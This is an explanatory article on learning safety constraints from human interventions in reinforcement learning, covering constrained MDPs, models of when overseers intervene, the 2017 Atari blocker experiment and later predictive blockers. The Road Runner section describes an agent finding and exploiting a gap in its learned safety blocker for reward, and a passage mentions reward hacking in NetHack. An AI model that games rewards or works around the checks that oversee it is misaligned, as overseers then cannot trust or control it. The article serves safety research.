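# Learning safety constraints from human interventions

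## What an intervention says about safety

Many systems that learn to act, such as robots, driving software and game-playing programs, do some of their learning while a person watches and can override them. Learning safety constraints from human interventions means treating each override as evidence of a limit that nobody wrote down. An algorithm uses a record of when the person did and did not step in to fit a function that takes a situation and a proposed action and returns a safe-or-unsafe label, a penalty or a probability of harm. Engineers can use that function to train the agent, or to screen its actions before it acts once the person has left.

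The overseer is the person who watches the agent. An intervention is any act by which the overseer overrides the agent while it is running, and a constraint is a condition that must hold no matter what the agent would gain by breaking it.

The subject draws on interactive imitation learning and safe reinforcement learning. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) define interactive imitation learning as learning from a teacher who gives feedback while the learner runs. Safe reinforcement learning supplies the mathematics of constraints. Interventions are appealing partly because people already make them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point to the human drivers who oversee self-driving cars and the licensed drivers who oversee learners. They also argue that hand-written programs for recognizing danger do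 not scale to domains where accidents are diverse. The ideas below are illustrated with a driving lesson in a car with dual controls, where the pupil is the agent and the instructor is the overseer.

### Reward, cost and budget

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$ and picks an action $a$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action (this is the "Markov" part), and $\mathcal{R}$ gives a reward, which is just a number. In the lesson, the state would hold the car's position and speed and whatever else is on the road, the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, and the reward might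 be progress along the route. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions in each state. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones.

A policy that maximizes $J$ will cut across the pavement whenever the time saved outweighs what the reward function deducts for doing so. Designers can raise the deduction, but then somebody has to price every kind of harm in units of progress, in advance. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traces to work by Altman in 1999, avoids this by keeping a second account. A cost function $C(s,a)$ assigns penalties to unsafe states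 or actions, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of those costs, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. The usual way to solve it is to fold the constraint back into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and adjusting the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, with a small step size $\alpha$ and a floor at zero. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains, this raises the penalty while the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it while the agent is under budget. If the budget is 1 unit of cost per lesson, the current policy incurs 3, and $\alpha$ is 0.1,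 then $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 and unsafe driving is penalised slightly more. The designer only has to choose how much kerb-mounting to tolerate, because the algorithm adjusts the penalty. Implementations usually keep separate running estimates of future reward and future cost, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If an action's expected cost is above the state's average, the action is more dangerous than usual for that state.

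The multiplier $\lambda$ adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until cost has dropped below budget, by which time it may be too high. The agent then becomes overly cautious, $\lambda$ falls, and the violations return. *Responsive Safety* treats this oscillation as a control engineering problem and damps it by making $\lambda$ respond to the current violation and its trend as well as the accumulated total. The budget also limits only the average cost, so with $d$ above zero, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still occasionally run someone over. Setting $d = 0$ rules that out in theory, but because costs are never negative, the multiplier can then never fall.

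All of this assumes that $C$ exists. An engineer can write it down for mounting a kerb, but probably not for driving too close to a cyclist, given the wet road and the way she keeps looking over her shoulder. In cases like the cyclist's, it becomes useful to record when the instructor presses the second brake pedal.

### Blocks, takeovers and stops

Interventions come in different physical forms, and the form decides what ends up in the record.

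A block replaces one action, as when a driving instructor holds the brake to stop a pupil from pulling out of a side road. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action at every step, and substitutes a safe action if the proposal is catastrophic. Each step yields the pair $(s,a)$ and a label for whether the overseer blocked the action. Blocks give the cleanest data of any intervention because each label judges a specific action in a specific state. They also demand the most, because the environment has to run slowly enough for a person to inspect each proposal. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, consider this unrealistic for most robots, because their overseers must decide whether to intervene before they see what the robot will do.

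In a takeover, the instructor grabs the wheel, steers for some seconds and hands the car back, so the log contains a stretch of the pupil's driving followed by a stretch of the instructor's. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) counts the early part of the pupil's stretch as good enough and the last part before the takeover as bad, and uses the instructor's actions as examples to imitate. A takeover therefore provides both a warning and a demonstration of recovery, but it doesn't directly mark the pupil's mistake. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) notes that the takeover flag switches on some time after the mistake and that every frame under the flag shows the human's actions, so a program that treats flagged frames as the agent failing mislabels the human's driving.

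A stop ends the run, as when a driving instructor brakes to a standstill and switches off the engine. The data then contain the pupil's trajectory and the time it ended, but don't show which action would have been better or what a recovery looks like. One bit per run is very little information, though an emergency button is often the only control an overseer has.

None of these records show what would have happened without the intervention. If the instructor brakes and no collision follows, nobody finds out whether the pupil would have braked too. The label is therefore a person's forecast of harm, and the quality of a constraint fitted to such labels depends on the quality of the forecasts.

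### What the overseer may have meant

Suppose a driving instructor takes the wheel halfway round a bend. The pupil may have just turned it the wrong way, in which case the action was bad, but a different one in the same place would have been fine. Or the pupil may have been steering as well as anyone could after entering the bend far too fast, in which case the state was bad because of a mistake made fifty metres earlier. Spencer and colleagues build their method on this ambiguity, treating expert feedback as information about the quality of the state, the action, or both. The pupil may also have been doing nothing dangerous, and the instructor would just have taken a wider line or changed down sooner.

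These readings call for different constraints. If the action was bad, the learned rule should forbid that action in that state and allow the alternatives. If the state was bad, the rule should keep the agent from reaching it, which means penalizing earlier actions that looked harmless. If the instructor merely had a different style, the rule should forbid nothing. When the state was bad, it also matters whether "bad" means the crash itself or the point from which a crash is unavoidable.

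Interventions that reflect a difference of style are the most troublesome for safety work, because they can teach an algorithm that safe behaviour is unsafe. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) argue that people tend to step in when progress has stalled for a while, more than in response to any single bad action, and that their corrections often follow a different strategy from the agent's. Suppose a learner driver waits at a roundabout for a generous gap while a queue builds up behind, and the instructor loses patience and drives on. An algorithm that treats every takeover as a sign of danger will learn that waiting at roundabouts is unsafe.

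A designer can make interventions less ambiguous by telling the overseer when to intervene. Saunders and colleagues reserve blocking for actions the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, so the overseer would block the agent from hitting a pedestrian but not from driving slowly. How well this works depends on how consistently the overseer follows the rule. The rule also doesn't establish how good the overseer's own alternative is. *RLIF* (2023) points out that an expert can correctly see that a robot is choosing poor actions without being able to perform the task any better. In that case, the timing of the intervention deserves more trust than the correction that follows it.

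### What decides the moment

Even when danger is a person's only reason for intervening, where they step in depends on at least the hazard, the system's dynamics, their prediction of what the agent will do next, and their own caution and reaction time.

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, put most of these into one model. The hazard is a set of states to keep out of, such as those in which the car overlaps a wall. The dynamics determine how early the car must turn to miss it. From both they compute a value $V(x)$ for each state $x$, roughly the smallest clearance the car would have from then on if it steered as well as possible while every disturbance went against it. Where $V$ is negative, nobody can guarantee a miss. The supervisor, however, works from their own idea of how the car handles, which may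 be wrong, and so from their own value function $V_S$. They step in when

$$V_S(x) = \mu + w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is a safety margin (the caution) and $w$ is random error from misperception and varying reaction time.

This value function supposes the best possible steering, which no instructor expects of a pupil. Korkmaz and Bıyık add the missing prediction. In their model a person who would take action $a$ in state $s$ intervenes with probability

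$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big).$$

Here $Q$ measures how well things turn out after an action, $\hat{\pi}$ is the person's mental model of the agent, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the total into a probability. The instructor is likely to intervene when their own action looks better than what they expect from the pupil by enough to justify the effort. Because $Q$ reflects severity, the instructor would brake sooner for a cyclist than for a traffic cone.

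Both models depend only on the present moment, which Teegavarapu and colleagues object to. Their model compares the value of the current state with the value of the state some steps earlier, and makes an intervention likely when the gain is too small. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) also uses history, but it adds up errors over a window until they exceed the overseer's tolerance, which is low for an attentive overseer and higher for a distracted one. A single large error can still exceed the tolerance at once. Real overseers probably do some of each.

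These causes leave similar traces, which is a problem for anyone fitting a constraint. An instructor who brakes thirty metres before a junction may be cautious, may believe the brakes are weak, or may have seen this pupil miss a stop line last week. Reaction time matters too, since at 50 km/h one extra second shifts the recorded braking point by about 14 metres. The explanation hardly matters while the car and pupil stay the same, but it does once either changes. A boundary that reflects braking distance should move on a wet road, while one that reflects distrust of the pupil should move as the pupil improves. The overseer may change as well. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) links familiarity with a robot to later intervention, because people who know the machine give it more time to recover on its own, while novices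 step in early.

### Silence

In most logs, the overseer does not intervene at most steps. Discarding those steps would waste data. Spencer and colleagues, like Korkmaz and Bıyık, treat them as approval, reasoning that the person could have stepped in and chose not to, so the agent's behaviour was good enough. This reading is hard to avoid when learning a constraint, because a classifier also needs examples of safe actions.

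Its strength depends on how often the overseer misses something. Take invented numbers. Suppose 2% of a pupil's actions are unsafe and the instructor needlessly interrupts 5% of the safe ones. If the instructor misses one unsafe action in a hundred, an action that passes in silence is unsafe with probability

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.01}{0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0002.$$

If the instructor misses thirty in a hundred, the figure is about 0.006, thirty times higher. Misses also come in clumps, since an instructor who glances at a phone misses ten seconds of driving at a stretch. A thousand steps without an intervention are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand independent approvals.

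Zhu and colleagues list ordinary reasons why people intervene late: they get distracted, they can't see small errors until these have built up, they come to trust the agent, or they wait to see whether it recovers by itself. As a result, runs that nobody interrupted include some unsafe steps, and the seconds before a takeover include some safe ones. High effort has a similar effect. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, a person with a large $c$ acts only when the gap is extreme, so a good deal of mediocre driving goes uninterrupted.

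*Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) criticizes learning from interventions for requiring someone to watch constantly and react quickly. People are bad at this, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how operators who seldom need to act drift into passive monitoring and lose track of the situation. Even people who are engaged and confident can miss a defect that gives no outward sign, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). The absence of interventions is therefore likely to become weaker evidence of safety as the agent improves, which is also when its designers would most like to treat it as proof.

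The common fix is to treat the steps just before an intervention separately. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) puts those steps in their own class, whose length depends on the operator's reaction time. Sa and colleagues start the "mistake" label 1.5 seconds before the takeover and exclude the 3.5 seconds before that from their mistake detector's loss because they are ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues ask the overseer afterwards roughly how late they intervened. A longer window is more likely to contain the real mistake, but it also wrongly flags more harmless steps. None of these fixes identifies dangerous steps that never led to an intervention.

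### A constraint or a penalty

A simpler way to use interventions is to subtract from the agent's reward each time one happens, so that the agent learns to avoid the actions that trigger them. This needs no separate model of danger, but whatever the agent learns stays in its own policy. Saunders and colleagues stress that an agent without prior knowledge or a model of its environment will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized. The penalty must also be large, or the agent will sometimes get more reward by breaking the rule.

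A learned constraint is a function of state and action that is separate from the agent. A program can evaluate it before the agent acts and substitute another action if the proposed one is unsafe, so the protection does not depend on what the agent has learned or forgotten. The blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained for Atari games works this way, as do barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. Engineers can also attach the same function to a different agent.

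Saunders and colleagues combine the two approaches by blocking the action and also applying a penalty. A cost function in a CMDP falls between the two. Engineers can reuse it to train another agent, but training enforces it as a penalty, weighted by an adjustable multiplier, and nothing checks individual actions unless someone adds a filter. Under either approach, a new agent will reach states and propose actions that the first one never did. The overseer never judged these, so the learned function can only extrapolate to them.

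## The Atari blocker of 2017

Research on learning constraints from interventions largely starts with an experiment that Saunders and colleagues ran on three Atari games in 2017. They wanted an agent to learn a task without causing any catastrophes, even at the start, before it has learned anything, and without a person having to watch all of training. In their scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), a person blocks catastrophic actions for a few hours. A classifier, the blocker, then learns to imitate the person's decisions and takes over.

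Two of the team had helped to sketch the idea a few months earlier in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The paper begins with worlds that have few enough states for a table. A program stores every blocked pair of state and action, and once the agent has tried each catastrophic action once, the table is complete and the person can leave. This doesn't work for a video game or a real road, because exactly the same state hardly ever comes up twice. For such cases the paper proposes a classifier, which would replace the person once it passed a test on examples held out from training. In the paper's own experiment, a program rather than a human blocked the agent whenever its paddle was about to break a speed limit. Saunders and colleagues used human overseers and a classifier that had to generalize from the actions those overseers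 had blocked.

### Training the blocker

An Atari agent's deaths do no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, a table tennis game, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the agent's bird along a road, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

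The agents were standard for the time. Those for Pong and Road Runner used A3C, which adjusts the agent's probability of picking each action. The agent for Space Invaders used Double DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration.

Saunders and Sastry acted as the overseers, slowing the game down and watching a fresh agent for about 4.5 hours. Whenever they blocked an action, they also replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. The stored states, proposed actions and block labels became the blocker's training data.

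In Space Invaders this procedure nearly left a large gap in the data. The agent starts on the left of the screen, and after the overseer blocked it a few times from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it was safe from penalties. It almost never went under the middle and right barriers, so the overseer had little to block there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would have taken about 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

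After the 4.5 hours they paused the game and trained the blocker, a small convolutional neural network, which is the usual kind of network for images. It takes the screen and the proposed action and returns a number $B(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The Pong blocker had only two convolutional layers with four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units. It did, however, see the game in colour and at a higher resolution than the agent it supervised. Training minimized the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

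$$-\,y \log B(s,a) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - B(s,a)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the overseer blocked the action and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when the output is close to the label.

This loss treats the two possible errors alike, although they differ a great deal in this setting. A false alarm costs the agent one move, whereas a missed catastrophe is the very thing the scheme is supposed to prevent. The researchers dealt with this after training, through the threshold $\tau$ above which the blocker stops an action:

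$$\text{block } a \text{ in } s \quad \text{if} \quad B(s,a) > \tau.$$

Saunders and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ very low at first, so that the blocker stops far too many actions, and then raising it until the agent can learn the game. With $\tau$ at 0.05, for example, the blocker stops an action for which the network outputs 0.1, even though the action is probably harmless. In a shorter version of the paper from 2018, they add that they chose $\tau$ based on the catastrophes they had recorded. A low threshold can ensure that the blocker catches all of those, but it gives less protection against a catastrophe that looks unlike any of them, because the network's output for it could be close to zero.

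The blocker also needs a replacement for each action it blocks. In Pong the replacement was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own action without the firing. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the blocker never stopped the action with the lowest output, so that the agent always had a move left. That rule is reasonable as long as at least one action is safe, but if every action leads to death, the blocker still lets one through.

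Once the blocker was in place, the overseer left and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker did not learn during that time, so it kept applying the judgments two people had made in one afternoon. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains a similar predictor of takeovers for robot hands, warns that such a model reflects the operator's threshold and habits and may need recalibrating for someone more or less cautious. This probably mattered little for the Atari blocker because the catastrophes were clear-cut.

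### Results, and why a penalty was not enough

Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At the lower rate, ten million frames still contain about a thousand deaths.

Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking slowed learning, even though the agent's controls sometimes did something other than what it chose. Their blocked agents improved faster than agents that only received penalties, and scored better overall. In Pong, though, blocking probably lowered the score slightly. Pages from an earlier draft, reproduced in Evans's slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, show the blocked agent ending with a slightly lower score than the penalized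 one, because the blocker stopped some safe moves.

The researchers mainly compared HIRL with agents that only received penalties. A person blocked these agents' catastrophic actions at the start of training, as in HIRL. After that, nothing blocked them, and each catastrophe brought a large negative reward. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total reward an unrestricted agent had earned, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The researchers couldn't do this in Space Invaders because their version of Double DQN clipped every reward to plus or minus one, which makes the comparison there weaker.

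Such an agent was bound to cause some catastrophes, but the researchers hoped the rate would soon drop to zero. It dropped to a low level in all three games and then seemed to stay there.

The researchers used Pong to investigate why agents kept attempting catastrophes. One possible explanation was that A3C picks actions at random according to its learned probabilities, so even a very unlikely action eventually comes up. Another was that the agent was forgetting what it had learned. To separate these explanations, they counted how often the blocked agent attempted a catastrophe, which shows how many it would have caused without the blocker. They compared these counts with and without two changes: making the agent deterministic, so that it always took its most probable action, and setting the learning rate to zero, so that its network stopped changing.

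| How the agent picks actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 |

Making the agent deterministic while it was still learning led to more attempts at catastrophic actions, which suggests that bad luck in picking actions was not the main cause. Attempts became rarer only when learning stopped. The researchers also tracked the probability that the agent gave to the catastrophic action after it had mastered Pong, and found that it kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. They concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on other things.

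The evidence for this is good, though it comes from one game and one algorithm. Freezing the network also helps only if the agent's probability of attempting the catastrophe is low at the time. If the researchers had stopped learning while that probability was 0.3, the frozen agent would presumably have kept attempting the catastrophe at that rate.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described how this happens. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains no examples of it. As the network trains on that experience, its estimate for the catastrophic action can drift, until the action looks attractive again and the agent tries it. A self-driving car that learned this way would have to hit pedestrians from time to time to keep its training from fading. Newer algorithms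 have the same weakness. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) finds it in PPO, a standard method, in a small four-room maze, where the agent avoids certain areas because of early errors and so never collects the data that would correct them.

Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy that still relies on penalties. They train a separate "fear model" to predict whether a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, and they keep all the dangerous states in a memory of their own, which supplies half of the examples in every training batch. The learning target for the agent's value estimate then becomes

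$$r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $Q$ is the agent's estimate of future reward, $F$ is the fear model's probability and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. On their toy problems, the agent learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. This suggests that the penalized agents in Pong failed because they had to remember the danger by themselves, and that a penalty from a model with a permanent memory can do better. The fear model still has to learn from catastrophes that have actually happened, however. The blocker learns from ones that the overseer prevented.

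### Other agents in Pong

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the Pong blocker works on agents it wasn't trained with. They attached it to A3C agents with different network designs and settings, to a Double DQN agent, and to an A3C agent they had trained to seek the forbidden zone by rewarding it for going there. The blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe without preventing the agents from mastering the game.

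The draft pages in Evans's slides help to explain this. They plot the blocker's output for a whole game of about a thousand frames against the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. The training data contained no frames with a distance below 20, because the overseer had always stepped in before the paddle got that far. The blocker therefore had to be accurate only in a narrow strip, and it was: it blocked "down" just above 20 and left the agent alone from about 23 upwards. It also blocked every "down" move below 20, where it had no training data, although its confidence fell the further it was from that data. It unnecessarily blocked most "up" moves there as well, but in Pong a blocked action is replaced with "up" anyway.

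So the blocker had learned something close to the right rule and applied it correctly to cases slightly beyond its examples. The rule is very simple, since it depends only on one coordinate of one object and the direction in which that object moves. The agent that seeks the zone is a demanding test because it constantly pushes against the boundary, but it can enter the zone only by moving down, and the overseer had blocked that move 120 times. The draft also reports ten million frames without a missed catastrophe, though even a clean record of that length only puts an upper limit on the blocker's failure rate.

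### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

Road Runner is harder, partly because there are many ways to touch the coyote and partly because dying can raise the score. The second level takes a long time to master, and an agent that dies at the right moment on the first level can repeat part of it and earn more points than it would by moving on. Researchers already knew that agents find this trick. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same pattern in other games, such as the dungeon game NetHack, where agents raised their score but neglected the achievement it was supposed to encourage. Researchers often respond by adding a constraint that rules out the trick. The blocker should have done this by preventing the agent from dying on the first level.

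With the first full version of the blocker, deaths were very rare until, after 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the researchers that the blocker still stopped the usual trick, but the agent had found another one. It moved along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The network presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looks different from the others in the game. A few earlier spikes in the death rate had given some warning, but the agent's reward fell each time, so it had not yet found a way to exploit those failures of the blocker for reward. In preliminary experiments, agents had also found other gaps in an earlier blocker.

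The agent does not model the blocker. It explores at random and receives a penalty when the blocker stops a fatal move. When a fatal move gets past the blocker at the right moment, the agent receives extra points, and training makes that move more common. Over millions of frames, this amounts to a search for the blocker's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues compare it to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong despite good accuracy elsewhere.

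This makes accuracy a seriously unreliable way to judge a blocker. Suppose a blocker catches 999 of every 1,000 catastrophic actions in a test set. If the agent's behaviour stayed the same, one in a thousand would get through. But if that action leads to a reward, the agent will learn to repeat it, and the share of catastrophic actions the blocker misses can rise towards 100%. Testing on held-out frames from the overseer's session doesn't help much, because they come from the same early stage of training as the frames the blocker learned from and have the same gaps.

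To repair the blocker, the researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames, then trained it again. The new blocker still let some deaths through, but the average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, the figure in their main results. Much of the problem therefore came from the overseers' mistakes, which are easy to make over several hours of judging frames. The researchers don't say whether the wrong labels involved the top of the screen, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from fixing errors there.

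In HIRL, the person stops watching once the blocker performs well, and this failure appeared long after that. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes, to label the new situations for the blocker. Some later systems keep a person available throughout. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to interrupt a robot and how to correct it, but a human can still take over.

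### What the labels cost

To find out whether the scheme could work on harder tasks, Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the average time the overseer needs to judge one frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the overseer has to look at for each one. In Pong the overseer took 0.8 seconds per frame, the blocker needed 120 examples, and one came up every 166 frames:

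$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds},$$

or about four and a half hours.

The cost was this low because the untrained agent kept steering into the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved like this, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds},$$

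which is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or well over 300 working days of eight hours. And this is to teach a network that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen. Faster overseers would not change the picture much. In Space Invaders they got through about 40,000 frames in four hours, which is 0.36 seconds per frame, and the researchers take 0.1 seconds as the limit of what a person can do. Even at that speed, the 120 examples would take two weeks.

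The formula implies that the better an agent already behaves, the longer a human has to watch it to build a blocker. This is a problem because even a well-behaved agent may need one. An agent that learned to be careful in one environment may not be careful in the next, and that is when an independent check is most useful.

Catastrophes that are hard to reach also raise $\rho$. Saunders and colleagues give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a building full of ledges. If walking off a ledge counts as a catastrophe, the overseer has to stay until the agent has reached every room with ledges. They estimate that this would take up to 100 million frames and at least a year of a person's time. They took the frame count from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), in which an agent with a bonus for exploring had seen 15 rooms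 after 50 million frames, compared with two for an agent without the bonus.

Agents now learn from far less play than they did in 2017. A common benchmark, Atari 100k, allows an agent only 100,000 decisions per game, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates to 1.85 hours of play. Within that limit, recent agents beat human players at some of the benchmark's 26 games, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). At 0.8 seconds per decision, an overseer could check a whole training run in about 22 hours, so the year of labour no longer applies to games like these.

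A more efficient agent doesn't necessarily make the blocker easy to train. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that such an agent may also learn to avoid catastrophes quickly, so they become rare in the blocker's training data. A person could then watch the whole run without a catastrophe happening and still not have enough examples to train a blocker that works once they stop watching.

"Trial without Error" lists several ways to reduce the human time needed, none of which was fully tested. An agent could explore aggressively at the start, or train in a simulator to look for catastrophes, so that the overseer sees many of them early. Starting the Space Invaders agent under different barriers was a small version of this idea. The overseer could also explain what made an action catastrophic, which takes longer per label but might mean that the blocker needs fewer labels. Or a program could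 call the overseer only when the agent gets close to something dangerous or unfamiliar. This would save the most time, but the program would have to call the overseer every time a new kind of catastrophe was near, so it would need to be as reliable as the blocker was supposed to be.

### Catastrophes with a last-second escape

The experiment was easier because the catastrophes in all three games are what Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable*, meaning the agent can avoid them by acting differently just before they happen. A paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up, and an agent about to shoot its own barrier can hold its fire. On the first level of Road Runner, the bird can escape the coyote by running. In contrast, when an agent is about to lose a point in Pong, there is often no move that would reach the ball, because the mistake came hundreds of frames earlier.

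The researchers used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so that the overseers didn't need to be good at the games. They only had to see that something bad was about to happen and know one action that would prevent it. This restriction also makes the labels easier to interpret, because when the overseer blocks a move, that move was the problem in that state and another move would have been fine.

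Both advantages disappear when there is no last-second escape. Abel and colleagues compare a slow car, which can brake just in front of an obstacle, with a fast one, whose driver has to recognize the danger earlier. In his slides, Evans adds the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, and notes that in some Atari games, scoring points without ever dying would require playing very well from the start. The overseer would then have to be an expert, and the classifier would have to learn to judge positions as an expert does. Four and a half hours of labels and a network with a few dozen units would not be enough for that.

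Evans suggests that the overseer could block actions well before they become dangerous. This makes up for slow reactions, and the resulting rule may be easier for a network to learn. But the agent loses some freedom, and the overseer has to know how early to block. Later researchers have instead tried blockers that predict several steps ahead.

Saunders and colleagues note that driving has both kinds of accident. If a pupil enters a bend too fast and the instructor intervenes halfway round, a blocker trained on that intervention would learn to block whatever the pupil was doing at that moment. The action it needed to block came earlier, when the pupil failed to slow down on the straight.

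## Blockers that predict several steps ahead

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *non-local* for catastrophes that no last-second action can prevent, such as the crash that follows when a car enters a bend too fast. A blocker must act several steps earlier to prevent them.

How far ahead a blocker has to see depends on the agent's dynamics. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed $v$ and can slow down by at most $b$ metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. If the driver doesn't brake, the car covers that distance in

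$$\frac{v^2/2b}{v} = \frac{v}{2b}$$

seconds, so a blocker that foresees the crash any later than this is too late. If $b$ is 6, it needs 0.4 seconds of warning at 18 km/h and 2.1 seconds at 90 km/h. For a program that picks ten actions a second, that is about 4 steps and 21 steps, and on a wet road with half the grip both figures double.

If the overseer blocks early, as Evans suggests, the classifier has to learn a person's instinct for stopping distances. Alternatively, the overseer can keep labelling obvious dangers while a dynamics model predicts future states. This model is a network that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Feeding its predictions back into it lets it predict several steps ahead.

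### A model that helps to gather labels

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a dynamics model with a human-trained blocker to reduce the hours of oversight. The paper did not use the model to check whether an action was safe. The blocker still took one state and one proposed action as input, and if it rejected the action, the agent had to choose again.

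The researchers used the model to choose actions. They trained it on 50 episodes of random exploration, then let a planner take over for 150 episodes. At each step, the planner generated a set of random action sequences, used the model to predict the total reward of each, and executed the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. This is a simple form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, acts once and then plans again. The researchers saved the runs that reached the goal and used them to give an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a head start. That agent then trained for another 1,000 episodes with the blocker in place.

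The labels came from people, who watched the agent through a web interface and blocked unsafe moves for the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps. There were two tasks. In one, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid without stepping into fire. In the other, Island Navigation, it sees a small image of an island and must reach a goal without walking into the water. Prakash and colleagues counted catastrophes over 1,200 episodes of training:

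| Agent | Grid with fire | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 162 | 188 |
| Standard agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Agent with dynamics model | 49 | 100 |
| Agent with dynamics model and blocker | 7 | 22 |

The combination clearly did best, and the model reduced catastrophes even without a blocker. Prakash and colleagues suggest that an agent that learns the task quickly also learns quickly to avoid bad states, so it depends less on the blocker.

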